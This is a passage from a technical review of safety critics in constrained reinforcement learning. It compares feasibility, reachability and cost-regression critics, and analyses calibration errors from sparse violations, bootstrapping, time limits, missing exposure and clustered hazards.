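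## Predicting feasibility instead of accumulated cost

The critics described so far all add up danger, either by regressing the total or by computing it from hazards. Some researchers argue that a sum is the wrong target when a single violation is unacceptable. Suppose a drone must stay out of a restricted zone, and its cost at each step is its distance inside the boundary in metres. A flight that strays 0.1 metres inside on 20 steps has the same undiscounted cost, 2, as a flight that goes 2 metres inside on one step. If there is a wall 1 metre inside the boundary, only the second flight hits it.

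An operator who can accept no violations has to set the budget at or near zero, and CMDP methods work badly with such budgets. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. This may be because the update rule lowers the Lagrange multiplier λ only when the cost return is below the budget. Costs are never negative, so with a budget of zero λ can rise but never fall. A positive budget lets λ fall but permits some violations on average. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) adds that the best budget varies from task to task.

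A budget is also little help once a violation is unavoidable. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall one metre away. The car will crash whatever it does next. A state is *feasible* if some policy could avoid all violations from there on. A feasibility critic therefore describes the safest possible policy, whereas a regression critic describes the policy in use.

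Ganai and colleagues prove that a policy's cost return from a state is zero if and only if the policy never violates the constraint from there, so the two approaches agree on which states have zero cost return. They differ in how they score the remaining states.

### Keeping the worst margin

A reachability critic replaces the sum with a maximum. Let h(s) be the constraint margin, which is positive inside the zone and negative outside it, so that −3 means three metres of clearance. The value of a run is its highest h. A flight with margins of −3, −1 and −2 has a value of −1, because it came within a metre of the zone. The two flights above have values of 0.1 and 2. For the safest policy in a deterministic environment, the value satisfies

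Q_h(s, a) = max{ h(s), V_h(s′) },

where V_h(s′) is the lowest Q_h available in the next state. An action is safe if its Q_h is at most zero.

This equation can have more than one solution, so developers usually add a discount. Li and colleagues train their critic on the target

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }.

The first term pulls the value toward the present margin, so the value may not reflect a distant violation. Suppose a robot's margin stays at −3 until a door closes on it, when the margin jumps to 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the value is positive up to 15 steps before the violation but negative earlier than that, so the critic would class those earlier states as feasible even if nothing could prevent the violation. With γ = 0.999, the value is positive up to 154 steps before. Castellano and colleagues object to discounting because an approximately safe set of states is not necessarily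 safe.

The 2022 method RCRL trained policies with this kind of value. Ganai and colleagues object that the value gives a weak training signal. If a policy removes some violations but not the worst one, the value stays the same at every state before the worst one, so training gives no credit for the improvement. The policy can also add any number of smaller violations before the worst one without changing that value. A flight that goes 2 metres inside the zone once has the same value as one that also spends 100 steps 1.9 metres inside, even though the sums of their violations would be very different.

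### RESPO

RESPO, the method that Ganai and colleagues propose, goes back to summing costs. It learns an ordinary cost critic together with p(s), the probability of any violation under the safest policy. It trains p on a stopping target, so p is in fact a discounted probability of the first violation. RESPO uses it to choose between two objectives. The policy minimises

(1 − p) (−V + λV_c) + p V_c,

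where V is the expected reward return and V_c the expected cost return. Where p is near 0, the agent pursues reward under a budget of zero. Where p is near 1, it ignores reward and tries to leave danger at the lowest total cost. The update of λ also has a weight of 1 − p, so states with an unavoidable violation hardly raise the price.

Training data come from the current policy, not the safest one. RESPO therefore updates p more slowly than the policy and its critics, but faster than λ. When Ganai and colleagues updated p faster, p followed the current policy and reward fell. Reward also fell when they updated p more slowly, which they attribute to λ growing too large in the meantime.

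RESPO generally earned the highest reward among the safety methods in simulated tests, with few or no violations. In PointButton, where a robot must reach buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. Ganai and colleagues also tested a version of RESPO that kept p but trained the policy on the worst margin instead of the sum, and its cumulative cost was very high. This is some evidence for using the sum, although a method that minimises cumulative cost has an advantage when cumulative cost is the measure.

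### Safe Score Matching

Li and colleagues' method, SSM, again uses the worst margin. In a feasible state, it trains the policy to favor high-reward actions among those with Q_h at or below zero. In an infeasible state, it trains the policy to reduce the worst violation ahead. Safe actions can form separate groups, such as steering left or right of an obstacle, and a policy that averaged them would steer into the obstacle. SSM therefore uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent both routes.

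If the critic's prediction has the wrong sign, an unsafe action could be accepted. Accepting only actions with Q_h at or below −ε prevents this, provided the critic's error never exceeds ε. With ε = 0.2 metres, for example, the drone would need a predicted clearance of at least 0.2 metres. Li and colleagues assume such a bound without establishing it, and their experiments keep the threshold at zero. They describe learning an accurate critic of this kind as an open challenge.

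They checked the critic's classifications by running the policy from states the critic had classed as safe. On two of three flight-control tasks, SSM had the highest share of correct "safe" predictions. On the third, where the drone repeatedly flies close to its altitude limits, SSM classed the fewest states as safe, and RESPO's "safe" predictions were correct more often than SSM's.

Li and colleagues also compared methods on two tasks with a speed limit, where the cost is the number of steps spent above the limit. CAL and ALGD train against an expected-cost budget of 25, and RAC comes from the same work as RCRL. The table gives averages over five training runs.

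| Method | Safety target | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | expected cost | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | expected cost | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| RESPO | expected cost and p | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| RAC | worst margin | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| SSM | worst margin | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |

SSM nearly eliminated violations on both tasks without giving up much reward. Its critic learns a worst margin, but that choice alone can't explain the result, because RAC's critic learns one too, and two of RAC's five HalfCheetah runs exceeded the speed limit at almost every step.

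### A safe-or-unsafe critic

Castellano and colleagues drop the margin and predict only whether the agent can avoid failure. Let i(s) be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Then

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × (lowest b available in the next state).

An action is unsafe (b = 1) if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. This recursive definition has no discount factor, so distant failures count as much as near ones.

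Without a discount, however, the equation has several solutions, including one that labels every state unsafe. If b is 1 in every next state, the right-hand side is 1 everywhere, so a critic can satisfy the equation perfectly and still be useless. Castellano and colleagues prove that for every other solution, some policy can stay safe forever from any state labeled safe. Such a solution may label other safe states unsafe, but only those from which the agent cannot reach the region labeled safe.

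Their remedy is to include data known in advance to be safe, for example a pendulum balanced upright. These examples keep the label 0 throughout training, so a critic that labels everything unsafe no longer fits the data. The program then does the following:

1. It runs episodes using actions that the critic considers safe.
2. It computes a label for each recorded step from the equation and keeps the unsafe ones.
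3. It trains the critic by cross-entropy on these and the known-safe examples until it reproduces every label.
4. It recomputes the labels with the updated critic and retrains if any no longer match.

In preliminary tests on an inverted pendulum, this critic outperformed a well-known safety critic. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and an exact solution to the equation, but a network may satisfy the equation at the recorded steps and still violate it elsewhere.

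The correct label is 1 whenever even the safest policy has a nonzero probability of failure, so a one-in-a-million risk gets the same label as near-certain failure. The network's output is therefore not a probability of violation, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

### Withholding reward after a violation

*SCPO* multiplies each reward by a predicted probability of safety. To define this probability, it assigns each state a 1 if it is safe and a 0 if it is unsafe, then multiplies these values along the run, so a single unsafe state makes the product 0. The critic predicts the average of this product, which is the probability of safety.

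Suppose a risky action has a reward of 200 and leads to a safe run half the time, while a cautious one has a reward of 20 and is always safe. Multiplying each reward by the probability of safety still favors the risky action, 100 to 20. *SCPO* therefore considers raising the probability to a power k. At k = 4, the risky action's reward shrinks to 12.5, below the cautious one's 20. As k grows, the reward for any action that isn't certain to be safe shrinks toward zero. The method requires rewards that are never negative, because cancelling a negative reward could make an unsafe action more attractive.

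"Safe" in *SCPO* means that the cost so far is within the budget, so the product is the probability of no violation only when the budget is zero.

Milosevic and colleagues instead use stochastic decision horizons, which lower the probability that later reward counts. They multiply both the current reward and the discount in the critic's target by this continuation probability, α.

In the strictest version, hard continuation, α is 0 for any violation and 1 otherwise. A run then "survives" to step t exactly when it has had no violation so far. Milosevic and colleagues use this to prove that hard continuation is exact for no-violation constraints: requiring survival to step t with probability at least 1 − δ is the same as requiring

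P(any violation by step t) ≤ δ.

However, their method constrains survival only until a random stopping time set by γ, not at every step. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is safe for 500 steps and then always violates the constraint still has a survival probability of 0.993.

With the softer version, α = e^(−λc), the survival probability can be a poor indicator of total cost. Suppose one run in ten has a violation of size 10 at its first step and the others have none. With λ = 0.9, the survival probability is about 0.90 and the expected cost is 1. If the violation has size 1,000 instead, the survival probability is still about 0.90, but the expected cost is 100. Milosevic and colleagues prove that no single survival probability can limit expected cost in general, though it can if the total violation up to the random stop follows an exponential distribution.

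Milosevic and colleagues tested this condition on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, which score agents against a cumulative cost budget of 25. With an unconstrained policy, Ant and HalfCheetah came closest to meeting it. On Ant, one of the two versions of their method earned a reward of 2,779 at a cost of 0.4, compared with 1,522 at a cost of 20.0 for CPO, an established cumulative-cost method. CarButton clearly failed the condition, and the two versions had costs of 303 and 311 on it after a million steps. On PointGoal, where the test was inconclusive, their costs were 59.6 and 57.6. The researchers conclude that some of these tasks need additive budgets, and that their method is not a general solver for such budgets.

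The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks because, by their count, no method met the budget on either task after a million steps. On CarButton, the cumulative-cost method that came closest to the budget had a cost of 32.1 and a reward below zero. After three million steps, one version of their method met the budget on PointGoal, with a reward of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3.

### Accumulating costs and persistent risk

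Some costs do accumulate. A delivery robot can run out of battery without any single step using too much, and a joint can wear out under loads that are each within its limit. Milosevic and colleagues accept that a sum is natural for fuel and total exposure. They also show why a rule based only on the current state and action cannot enforce such a limit exactly in every run. Suppose the budget is 1 and two runs reach the same state, one with an accumulated cost of 0 and the other with an accumulated cost of 1. An action that costs 1 is acceptable in the first run but not in the second, yet the rule has to treat both runs the same way.

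*SCPO* solves this by adding the cost so far to the state. A feasibility critic can then predict whether the agent will run out of budget. This makes the problem larger, and in *SCPO*'s example the number of states grows from 2 to 20. A limit on average exposure across many runs is harder to express this way, because one run can exceed the average without breaking the limit.

Randomness is a more basic problem for feasibility critics. Suppose even the safest action has a 0.0001 probability of causing a violation at every step. The probability of a violation is 0.63 over 10,000 steps and approaches 1 over an unlimited run. No state is feasible, so a binary critic would be correct to label every state unsafe. But it would not distinguish a per-step risk of 0.0001 from one of 0.01, while a cost critic's estimates would differ by a factor of 100. Ganai and colleagues call a yes-or-no definition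 too conservative and impractical in such settings, which is why RESPO predicts a probability.

Averaging the worst margin doesn't solve the problem either. If an action leads to a margin of −1 in 99% of runs and +5 in the other 1%, the average is −0.94, which looks safe. Li and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics in their analysis and leave probabilistic versions to future work.

An agent may also face hard and soft constraints together. In one RESPO experiment, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel. The hard constraints were to avoid the walls and not come within 0.5 metres of each other. The soft constraint was to stay no more than 0.8 metres apart, because a larger gap could interrupt communication. The drones never hit a wall, and they exceeded the 0.8-metre limit mainly in the tunnel, where one had to wait for the other.

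## Why direct regression often miscalibrates

In principle, squared error has the right target. If the actual cost return Y has mean m(x) for an input x, the expected squared error of a prediction f(x) is

E[(Y − f(x))²] = Var(Y) + (f(x) − m(x))².

The critic can't affect the first term, which is the spread of the outcomes. The second term is zero only if the critic predicts the mean. A critic that does so for every input is also calibrated.

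The argument assumes enough data from the policy in question, targets that are actual cost returns, and inputs that contain everything relevant to the cost. Safety critics often lack all three. Their data contain few violations, their targets include their own predictions, and their inputs may omit the number of steps over which cost accumulates.

### Mostly zero targets

Suppose 1% of runs from a given state end with a robot trapped in a hazard, with a cost return of 40, and the other runs have a cost return of 0. The mean is 0.4. If the data contain 50 runs from this state, there is a 61% chance that none is costly, in which case regression predicts 0. If one run is costly, it predicts 0.8. No set of 50 runs gives a prediction between 0 and 0.8. The errors would cancel out over many data sets, but a developer has only one, and it will probably make the state look perfectly safe.

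A neural network can pool data from similar states, which helps. But squared error barely penalizes small absolute errors, even when they are large relative to the mean. Predicting 0 where the mean is 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the expected loss. Predicting 4.9 where the mean is 5 is only 2% too low, but it adds 0.01, a hundred times as much.

*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safer policy gives the critic even fewer violations to learn from, so the critic's errors grow and the policy becomes less safe again. The paper calls this the safety paradox. Its critic predicts the discounted probability of the first violation, which is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps before that violation.

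Their proof covers a simpler case than the critic they train. It assumes that the estimate is an average over K complete runs, without bootstrapping, and it applies only to states from which the policy eventually violates the constraint. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ.

In a second theorem, Yang and colleagues show that a safer policy has an equal or larger σ in states far from any violation, under some assumptions about how the agent moves toward danger. μ also rises as violations become rarer, so the bound rises. They argue informally that the result extends to bootstrapped critics and discounted sums of cost.

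This bound is very loose, so a higher bound doesn't necessarily mean a higher error. Its second term stays the same however many runs are averaged, while the true error shrinks toward zero. With 100 runs, a constant hazard of 0.02 and γ = 0.97 (the value the paper uses for cost), the bound allows an error of 10.3 times the true value, while the actual standard error is 7.5% of the true value. At a hazard of 0.002, the bound is over 900 million times the true value and the standard error is 27% of it. The relative error grows as the policy becomes safer, as the paradox predicts, but the absolute error falls from 0.030 to 0.017. A rule that blocks actions above a fixed threshold depends on the absolute error.

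The proposed remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to cause violations while staying close to the main one. When more than 95% of recent actions look feasible, the second policy starts collecting half of the new data. Importance weights then correct for the difference between the two policies. In nearly all of 14 simulated tasks, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples without the second policy. Adding the second policy raised that share about tenfold in most of them.

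Yang and colleagues also compared the critics with recorded outcomes on 100,000 states in four of the tasks. FDPI's errors peaked sharply at zero, while those of the version without the second policy were more spread out. This comparison measures the critic itself, not just the policy, and supports the claim that a lack of violations harms the critic. It is not a full calibration test, because it doesn't group states by their predicted value. Most states in such data are safe, so a sharp peak at zero is weak evidence about errors on the dangerous ones.

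The policies also averaged fewer violating steps per episode. The average fell from 0.61 to 0.09 in PointGoal, a navigation task, and from 2.23 to 0.33 in a hopping task. But more violations in the data did not always help. When the second policy took over at 50% feasible actions instead of 95%, the average cost over eight tasks rose from 0.3% to 2% of an unconstrained agent's cost. The paper suggests that the data had become too different from the main policy's behaviour. FDPI also causes extra violations during training, so its developers intend it for simulators only.

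### Spreading a rare cost over earlier steps

Another remedy is to make the targets less sparse. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed data sets in which a supervisor stops each run at its first unsafe step. The only cost in such a run is a 1 at the end. The paper's method, RCI, trains a network to predict from the steps so far whether a run will end in a violation, and uses the change in that prediction at each step as that step's cost.

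Suppose the predictions after each of four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the fourth step is a violation. The changes are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.5. A correction of 0.1 on the last step brings the total to 1. With this correction, the redistributed costs always add up to the original cost, even if the network predicts badly. Gelo and colleagues use this to prove that redistribution leaves the set of permitted policies and the best policy unchanged.

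The proof concerns undiscounted sums. With a discount factor, moving costs to earlier steps raises the total, so a discounted budget would need a different value.

Redistribution also changes what the critic predicts, even without discounting. Before the fourth step in the example, the original remaining cost is 1, but the redistributed remaining cost is only 0.6 because the earlier steps already account for 0.4. If the network were already certain of a violation, the remaining cost would be zero. A critic trained on these costs therefore learns how much further the risk will rise rather than how high it is. Its predictions can still guide a policy, because the cost already assigned at any point in a run is the same for every action and doesn't affect their ranking. But a rule that used these predictions to block actions above a given probability of violation would let an agent act freely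 in the most dangerous states.

In simulated highway driving and a robot-arm task, RCI reduced violation rates roughly fivefold, with no statistically significant loss of reward. In maps of the learned critics, the critic trained on the original costs predicted almost no cost until the car was at the point of violation, while with RCI the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. Gelo and colleagues argue that denser costs allow more accurate critics, but their numerical results are about policies, and they don't compare any critic's predictions with observed frequencies. One of the methods that RCI outperformed is called "Hazard", but it adds the outputs of two classifiers, and the sum can exceed 1, so its result is not evidence against hazards fitted by likelihood.

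### Predictions outside the possible range

A probability lies between 0 and 1, and a cost return can't be negative if the individual costs can't be. The output layer of a regression network usually doesn't enforce these limits. If the true value is 0.001 and the critic predicts −0.02, the squared error is only about 0.0004. But in a penalised objective, a negative predicted cost acts as a small reward for the action.

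Developers can clip negative predictions to zero, but this adds an upward bias. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere and the critic's raw errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Clipping removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so the average prediction rises to 0.02. If the critic also bootstraps and every update adds a fresh error of this size, the average settles at about 0.07 for γ = 0.97.

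Yang and colleagues report that their critic should in theory be zero in every feasible state, but its targets are never negative, so approximation errors make it positive almost everywhere. They therefore treat an action as feasible if its predicted value is at most 0.1. With γ = 0.97, an action that is certain to lead to a violation 76 steps later has a value of 0.099, so it would be classed as feasible even with a perfect critic. They note that the threshold is valid only if violations from infeasible states always happen within a limited number of steps.

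A logistic output keeps predictions between 0 and 1, but it works poorly with squared error. Suppose the critic predicts 0.001 and a violation occurs. The gradient at the logistic function's input is about 0.002 with squared error and about 1 with cross-entropy, so the squared-error critic learns about 500 times more slowly from a mistake this large.

### Errors that bootstrapping copies

Bootstrapping can turn a small error into a large one. If every target is too low by 0.005, the critic's prediction eventually becomes too low by 0.005/(1 − γ), which is 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The critic would then predict 1.5 for a true cost return of 2.0. With a stopping target and a hazard of 0.02, the same error in each target grows only to 0.17, because a violation ends the chain of predictions. A regression on complete cost returns would keep the error at 0.005.

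*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes this build-up for agents that learn from fixed data sets, where data from other policies can make the critic underestimate cost. It also explains that the bias matters more for cost than for reward, because a reward critic can be wrong about every value and still lead to the right choices if it ranks the actions correctly. The paper's method compares predicted cost with a budget, so an underestimate can make an unsafe policy appear to be within budget even if the ranking is perfect. To guard against this, the method trains several critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which also rules out some safe policies.

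The policy comes to favor actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 1.0, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the ten predictions is about 0.54 on average. A policy with a budget of 0.7 would choose that action and appear to satisfy the constraint, even though the action's true cost is 1.0. The critic's errors average zero over all ten actions, so a test on randomly chosen actions would not detect the problem.

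*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes the frequent constraint violations during training in many constrained methods to underestimation bias. According to the paper, the bias is strongest while the agent is violating its constraint, because the policy update then concentrates on reducing predicted cost.

An agent that collects its own data partly corrects its critic's underestimates. When it takes an action whose cost the critic underestimated, the recorded cost raises the prediction, and the policy switches to another action. The agent incurs real costs with each correction. If the agent learns from a fixed data set, it can't make these corrections, and the low predictions remain in the critic's targets.

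### Episodes that end at a time limit

Many simulators reset a robot after a fixed number of steps, even if it could have carried on. If the training program treats the reset as a real ending, the target for the last step is that step's cost alone.

Suppose a robot has a hazard of 0.02 and continues after violations. At γ = 0.99, the true cost return is 2.0. If the simulator resets the robot every 100 steps and the critic's inputs don't include the time, one target in 100 leaves out the future. The critic then settles where

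Q = 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.99 × Q,

which gives 1.005. Treating just 1% of the steps as endings halves the predicted cost. With 1,000-step episodes, the prediction would be 1.82. To avoid the error, the program can keep the critic's prediction for the next state in the target when a run stops only because of the limit.

If the task actually ends after 100 steps, the true cost return depends on the time left. It falls from 1.27 at the first step to 0.02 at the last, with an average of 0.745. A critic without the remaining time as an input can't match these values. Regression on complete cost returns would at least predict the correct average, but the bootstrapped critic predicts 1.005, 35% too high, because its update treats the ending as equally likely at every step. In this case, adding the remaining time to the inputs fixes the problem.

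### Missing exposure

A related problem arises when a log records only the total number of violations in each segment of operation, such as a drive or a work shift. Suppose the hazard is always 0.02 per step and segments of 10 and 200 steps are equally common. The expected number of violations is 0.2 for a short segment and 4 for a long one. A critic that isn't given the segment length predicts the average, 2.1, for both. This is more than ten times the true value for short segments and about half the true value for long ones.

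An overall calibration check wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the cases predicted at 2.1 do average 2.1 violations. Developers would have to check each length separately. The prediction also fails if the mix of lengths changes. If 90% of later segments are short, the average falls to 0.58, but the critic still predicts 2.1.

Supplying the exposure fixes this, but a developer still has to choose how to combine the records. Suppose the data contain one segment of each length, with counts K₁ and K₂, and the steps are independent. There are at least three ways to estimate the hazard:

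- average the two rates: (K₁/10 + K₂/200) / 2
- fit the counts to the lengths by least squares, with a line through zero: (10K₁ + 200K₂) / (10² + 200²)
- use the binomial likelihood: (K₁ + K₂) / 210

All three estimates are correct on average, but they vary by different amounts from one data set to the next. At a hazard of 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.0227 for averaging the rates, 0.0099 for least squares and 0.0097 for the binomial estimate. Averaging the rates therefore has about 5.5 times the variance of the binomial estimate, while least squares has only about 1.04 times. In this example, most of the gain comes from supplying the exposure rather than from the likelihood.

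The result depends on the mix of lengths, as the table shows.

| Segments in the data | Variance, averaging rates | Variance, least squares | Variance, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 steps, one of 200 | 5.5 | 1.04 | 1 |
| One hundred of 10 steps, one of 200 | 1.18 | 3.9 | 1 |

In the second row, least squares does worst because it weights each segment's rate by the square of the segment's length. The single long segment therefore counts four times as much as all the short ones together, although the short ones contain five times as many steps. Averaging the rates now does well because nearly all the segments have the same length. The binomial estimate, total violations divided by total steps, is the most precise in both rows, but least squares gives exactly the same estimate if the training program divides each squared error by the segment's length.

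Adding the length as another input to the network may not be enough. The network could learn to predict expected counts of 0.2 for 10 steps and 4 for 200 and still be wrong for 1,000. A safer design is to have the network predict a per-step hazard and multiply it by the length, so that the expected count grows in proportion to the length.

### Critics checked against known answers

In most tasks nobody knows the true cost return, so researchers can't measure how wrong a critic is. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), Chen, Francis and colleagues avoided this problem by using two simple control tasks with known solutions. One is to keep a moving particle between two points by controlling its acceleration. The other is to steer a car into a circle at constant speed. The critic here has to identify the states from which the best controller succeeds.

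Chen and colleagues trained three critics on the same random actions: SQRL's bootstrapped regression, a version with the upward push from *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, and a reachability critic that tracks the worst margin. They scored each one by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen safe state as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The reachability critic scored close to 1 on both the particle and car problems. SQRL did reasonably well on the particle but worse on the car, and the conservative version did worse than SQRL on both.

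These scores measure ranking, not calibration, but the researchers chose AUROC because SQRL's accuracy depended heavily on the cut-off between safe and unsafe states. Both problems are deterministic, so the correct cost return is exactly 0 in every safe state, and any higher value should mean danger. SQRL had learned roughly which states were safer, but its values were not at the right level. A cut-off of exactly zero is a strict test, though, since even a tiny overestimate marks a safe state as dangerous.

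The comparison has other limits. The reachability critic learned from the distance to the boundary at every step, while the other two had only a failure signal, so its advantage may come from better data rather than its update rule. SQRL and the conservative version also used different discount factors, 0.9 and 0.99, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. For the conservative version, the researchers tried four strengths of the upward push, from 0.01 to 5, and chose the weakest.

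Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a calibration test in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the probability that an agent reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe area. They start with a bootstrapped estimate with a fixed discount factor γ, which multiplies each success by γ^T, where T is the number of steps to the goal. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and always takes 100 steps, the estimate at γ = 0.99 is 0.9 × 0.366, or 0.329.

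To undo this shrinkage, the estimate is divided by a compensation factor, which is the average of γ^T as predicted by a second network trained on successful runs. In the example, dividing 0.329 by 0.366 recovers the true probability of 0.9. The uncorrected estimate is never higher than the true probability, so it can serve as a guarantee. The correction loses this guarantee, because an error in the compensation factor can push the estimate too high. If the network predicted a factor of 0.3 in this example, the estimated probability would be 1.1.

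On FrozenLake, a small grid world with holes in the ice, Pan and colleagues compared both estimates with the true probability and found the corrected one much closer. This is evidence about the calibration of goal-reaching probabilities, not of accumulated cost estimates. In their larger control tasks, the agent's cumulative cost fell with the compensation factor and it still reached the goal at a high rate, but these policy outcomes don't show whether the probabilities were right.

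The same shrinkage is more dangerous when a critic predicts violations, because underestimating the chance of a violation makes an agent reckless, whereas underestimating the chance of success makes it cautious. The correction would also apply to violations. In the first section's example, with a hazard of 0.02 for 50 steps, the discounted probability of a first violation is 0.523. Dividing this by 0.822, the average of γ^T over runs with a violation, gives the true probability, 0.636. But a safety critic would have to learn this factor from runs with violations, and a safe policy produces few of them.

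## Where hazard models go wrong

Fitting hazards by likelihood accounts for exposure and needs no bootstrapped targets, but the simplest hazard models make assumptions that regression does not. They assume that cases with the same inputs are equally dangerous, that successive steps are independent, and that records never stop because of danger. Ordinary logs can violate all three assumptions.

### Unequal hazards

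Suppose half the robots in a fleet have a worn joint that the model's inputs don't show. Those robots have a hazard of 0.04 and the rest have a hazard of 0, so the mean hazard is 0.02. The table compares the fleet's true averages over 50 steps with the values for a single hazard of 0.02, both at γ = 0.99.

| Quantity | One hazard of 0.02 | Half 0, half 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of violations | 1.00 | 1.00 |
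| Discounted expected number | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Probability of at least one violation | 0.636 | 0.435 |
| Discounted probability of the first violation | 0.523 | 0.372 |

Each robot's expected number of violations is n × h, so the fleet's average is n times the mean hazard. Discounting changes the weight of each step, but the average is still proportional to the mean hazard. The probability of no violation is (1 − h)^n, which is not proportional to h. It is 1 for a sound robot and 0.130 for a worn one, an average of 0.565, but using the mean hazard gives 0.98^50, or 0.364. Because (1 − h)^n curves upward, using the mean hazard never underestimates the fleet's average probability of a violation. It can still underestimate the probability for particular robots. A worn robot's probability of a violation is 0.870, while the mean hazard gives 0.636.

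The gap arises because each robot keeps its hazard for the whole run. If the hazard were redrawn as 0 or 0.04 at every step, the probability would be 0.636.

Among robots that have not yet had a violation, the average hazard falls from 0.02 at the first step to 0.005 at the 50th, because the worn robots tend to have violations early and those remaining are mostly sound. A lead-time hazard can follow this decline, and the product of its survival factors is then correct. A constant hazard can't follow it, and comes out at 0.0121 when fitted to records that end at the first violation or after 50 steps. That gives roughly the right probability of a violation within 50 steps, 0.457, but over 200 steps it gives 0.913 when the true probability is 0.500. It also predicts 0.61 violations in 50 steps for a task that continues after violations, where the true number is 1.00. Summing the average hazards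 therefore gives the correct expected number of violations only if the averages include the steps after a first violation.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes a smoother case and credits the result to earlier work by Sozou. If hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.02, average survival after t steps is 1/(1 + 0.02t) in continuous time. At 500 steps that is 0.091, compared with 0.00005 for a single hazard of 0.02. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* shows how to update the expected hazard during a run when the initial belief is a gamma distribution, which includes the exponential as a special case. In this example, the expected hazard falls from 1/50 to 1/500 after 450 safe steps. A model can learn this decline only if its inputs include information about the run so far.

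Regression on complete outcomes avoids this problem because it fits the average of what happened, whether that is a cost return or an any-violation label. A bootstrapped critic with a stopping target still has the problem when the log continues after violations and has no fixed end, and the inputs contain no history. In one such log, the critic settles at 0.671, while the fleet's true average is 0.403. With an additive target, it correctly estimates cumulative cost at 2.0.

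### Clustered violations

An agent inside a forbidden zone usually violates the constraint at every step until it leaves. To measure these runs of violations, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. They divide the length of each episode's longest run of violations by the length of the episode, take the highest ratio in each batch of episodes, and average these maxima over part of training. In their illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but one has eight violating steps in a row and the other has at most three.

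One study compared five algorithms in Circle2D, a task in which an agent tries to get close to the center of a circular forbidden area. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC both had violations on 11% of training steps. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which corresponds to 10 and 25 consecutive violations in a 50-step episode. The maximum was taken over batches of ten episodes for CPO and one for WCSAC, which should have raised CPO's value, so the true difference may be larger. Each result averages only three training runs.

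A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest late EMCC on three of the four levels because it took the shortest route through the forbidden area. Its final policy had a cost of about 9 on those levels, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore read EMCC together with the cost return.

The likelihood treats each violating step as separate evidence, so it understates uncertainty when violations cluster. Suppose a log of 1,000 steps contains 20 violations from two visits to a forbidden zone, each lasting ten steps. The estimated average rate is 0.02, with a binomial 95% interval of about 0.012 to 0.031. But the log contains only two independent events. If visits occur at random and always last ten steps, the interval for the rate is 0.002 to 0.072. Regression needs just as many visits to learn the mean, and its intervals are also too narrow if they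 treat training steps as independent.

Results from Milosevic and colleagues suggest that violations cluster strongly in PointPush, a common benchmark in which a simulated robot pushes a box past hazards. Under an unconstrained policy, only 11% of episodes contained a violation, yet the average discounted cost was 4.8. If each violating step costs 1 and violations occur independently with the same probability at every step, that probability (the hazard) would have to be 0.048 to produce this cost at γ = 0.99. More than 99% of episodes would then have a violation within 100 steps.

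A beta-binomial likelihood allows for clustering by giving each record its own hazard, drawn from a beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The mean hazard is m = a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two steps in a record is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The number of violations K in n steps then has variance

Var(K) = n m (1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

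When ρ is close to zero, the variance is approximately binomial. With n = 50 and ρ = 0.1, it is 5.9 times the binomial variance. For 20 such records with a mean hazard of 0.02, the standard error of the estimated mean rises from 0.0044 to 0.0108.

The beta-binomial improves the uncertainty estimate but can still give the wrong probability of a violation. For the fleet with worn joints, a beta-binomial with the correct mean and variance gives 0.501, which is closer to the true 0.435 than the binomial's 0.636. The remaining error arises because each robot's hazard is either 0 or 0.04, and a beta distribution can't match that pattern. A developer also can't tell from the counts alone whether some robots are more dangerous throughout or one violation leads to the next.

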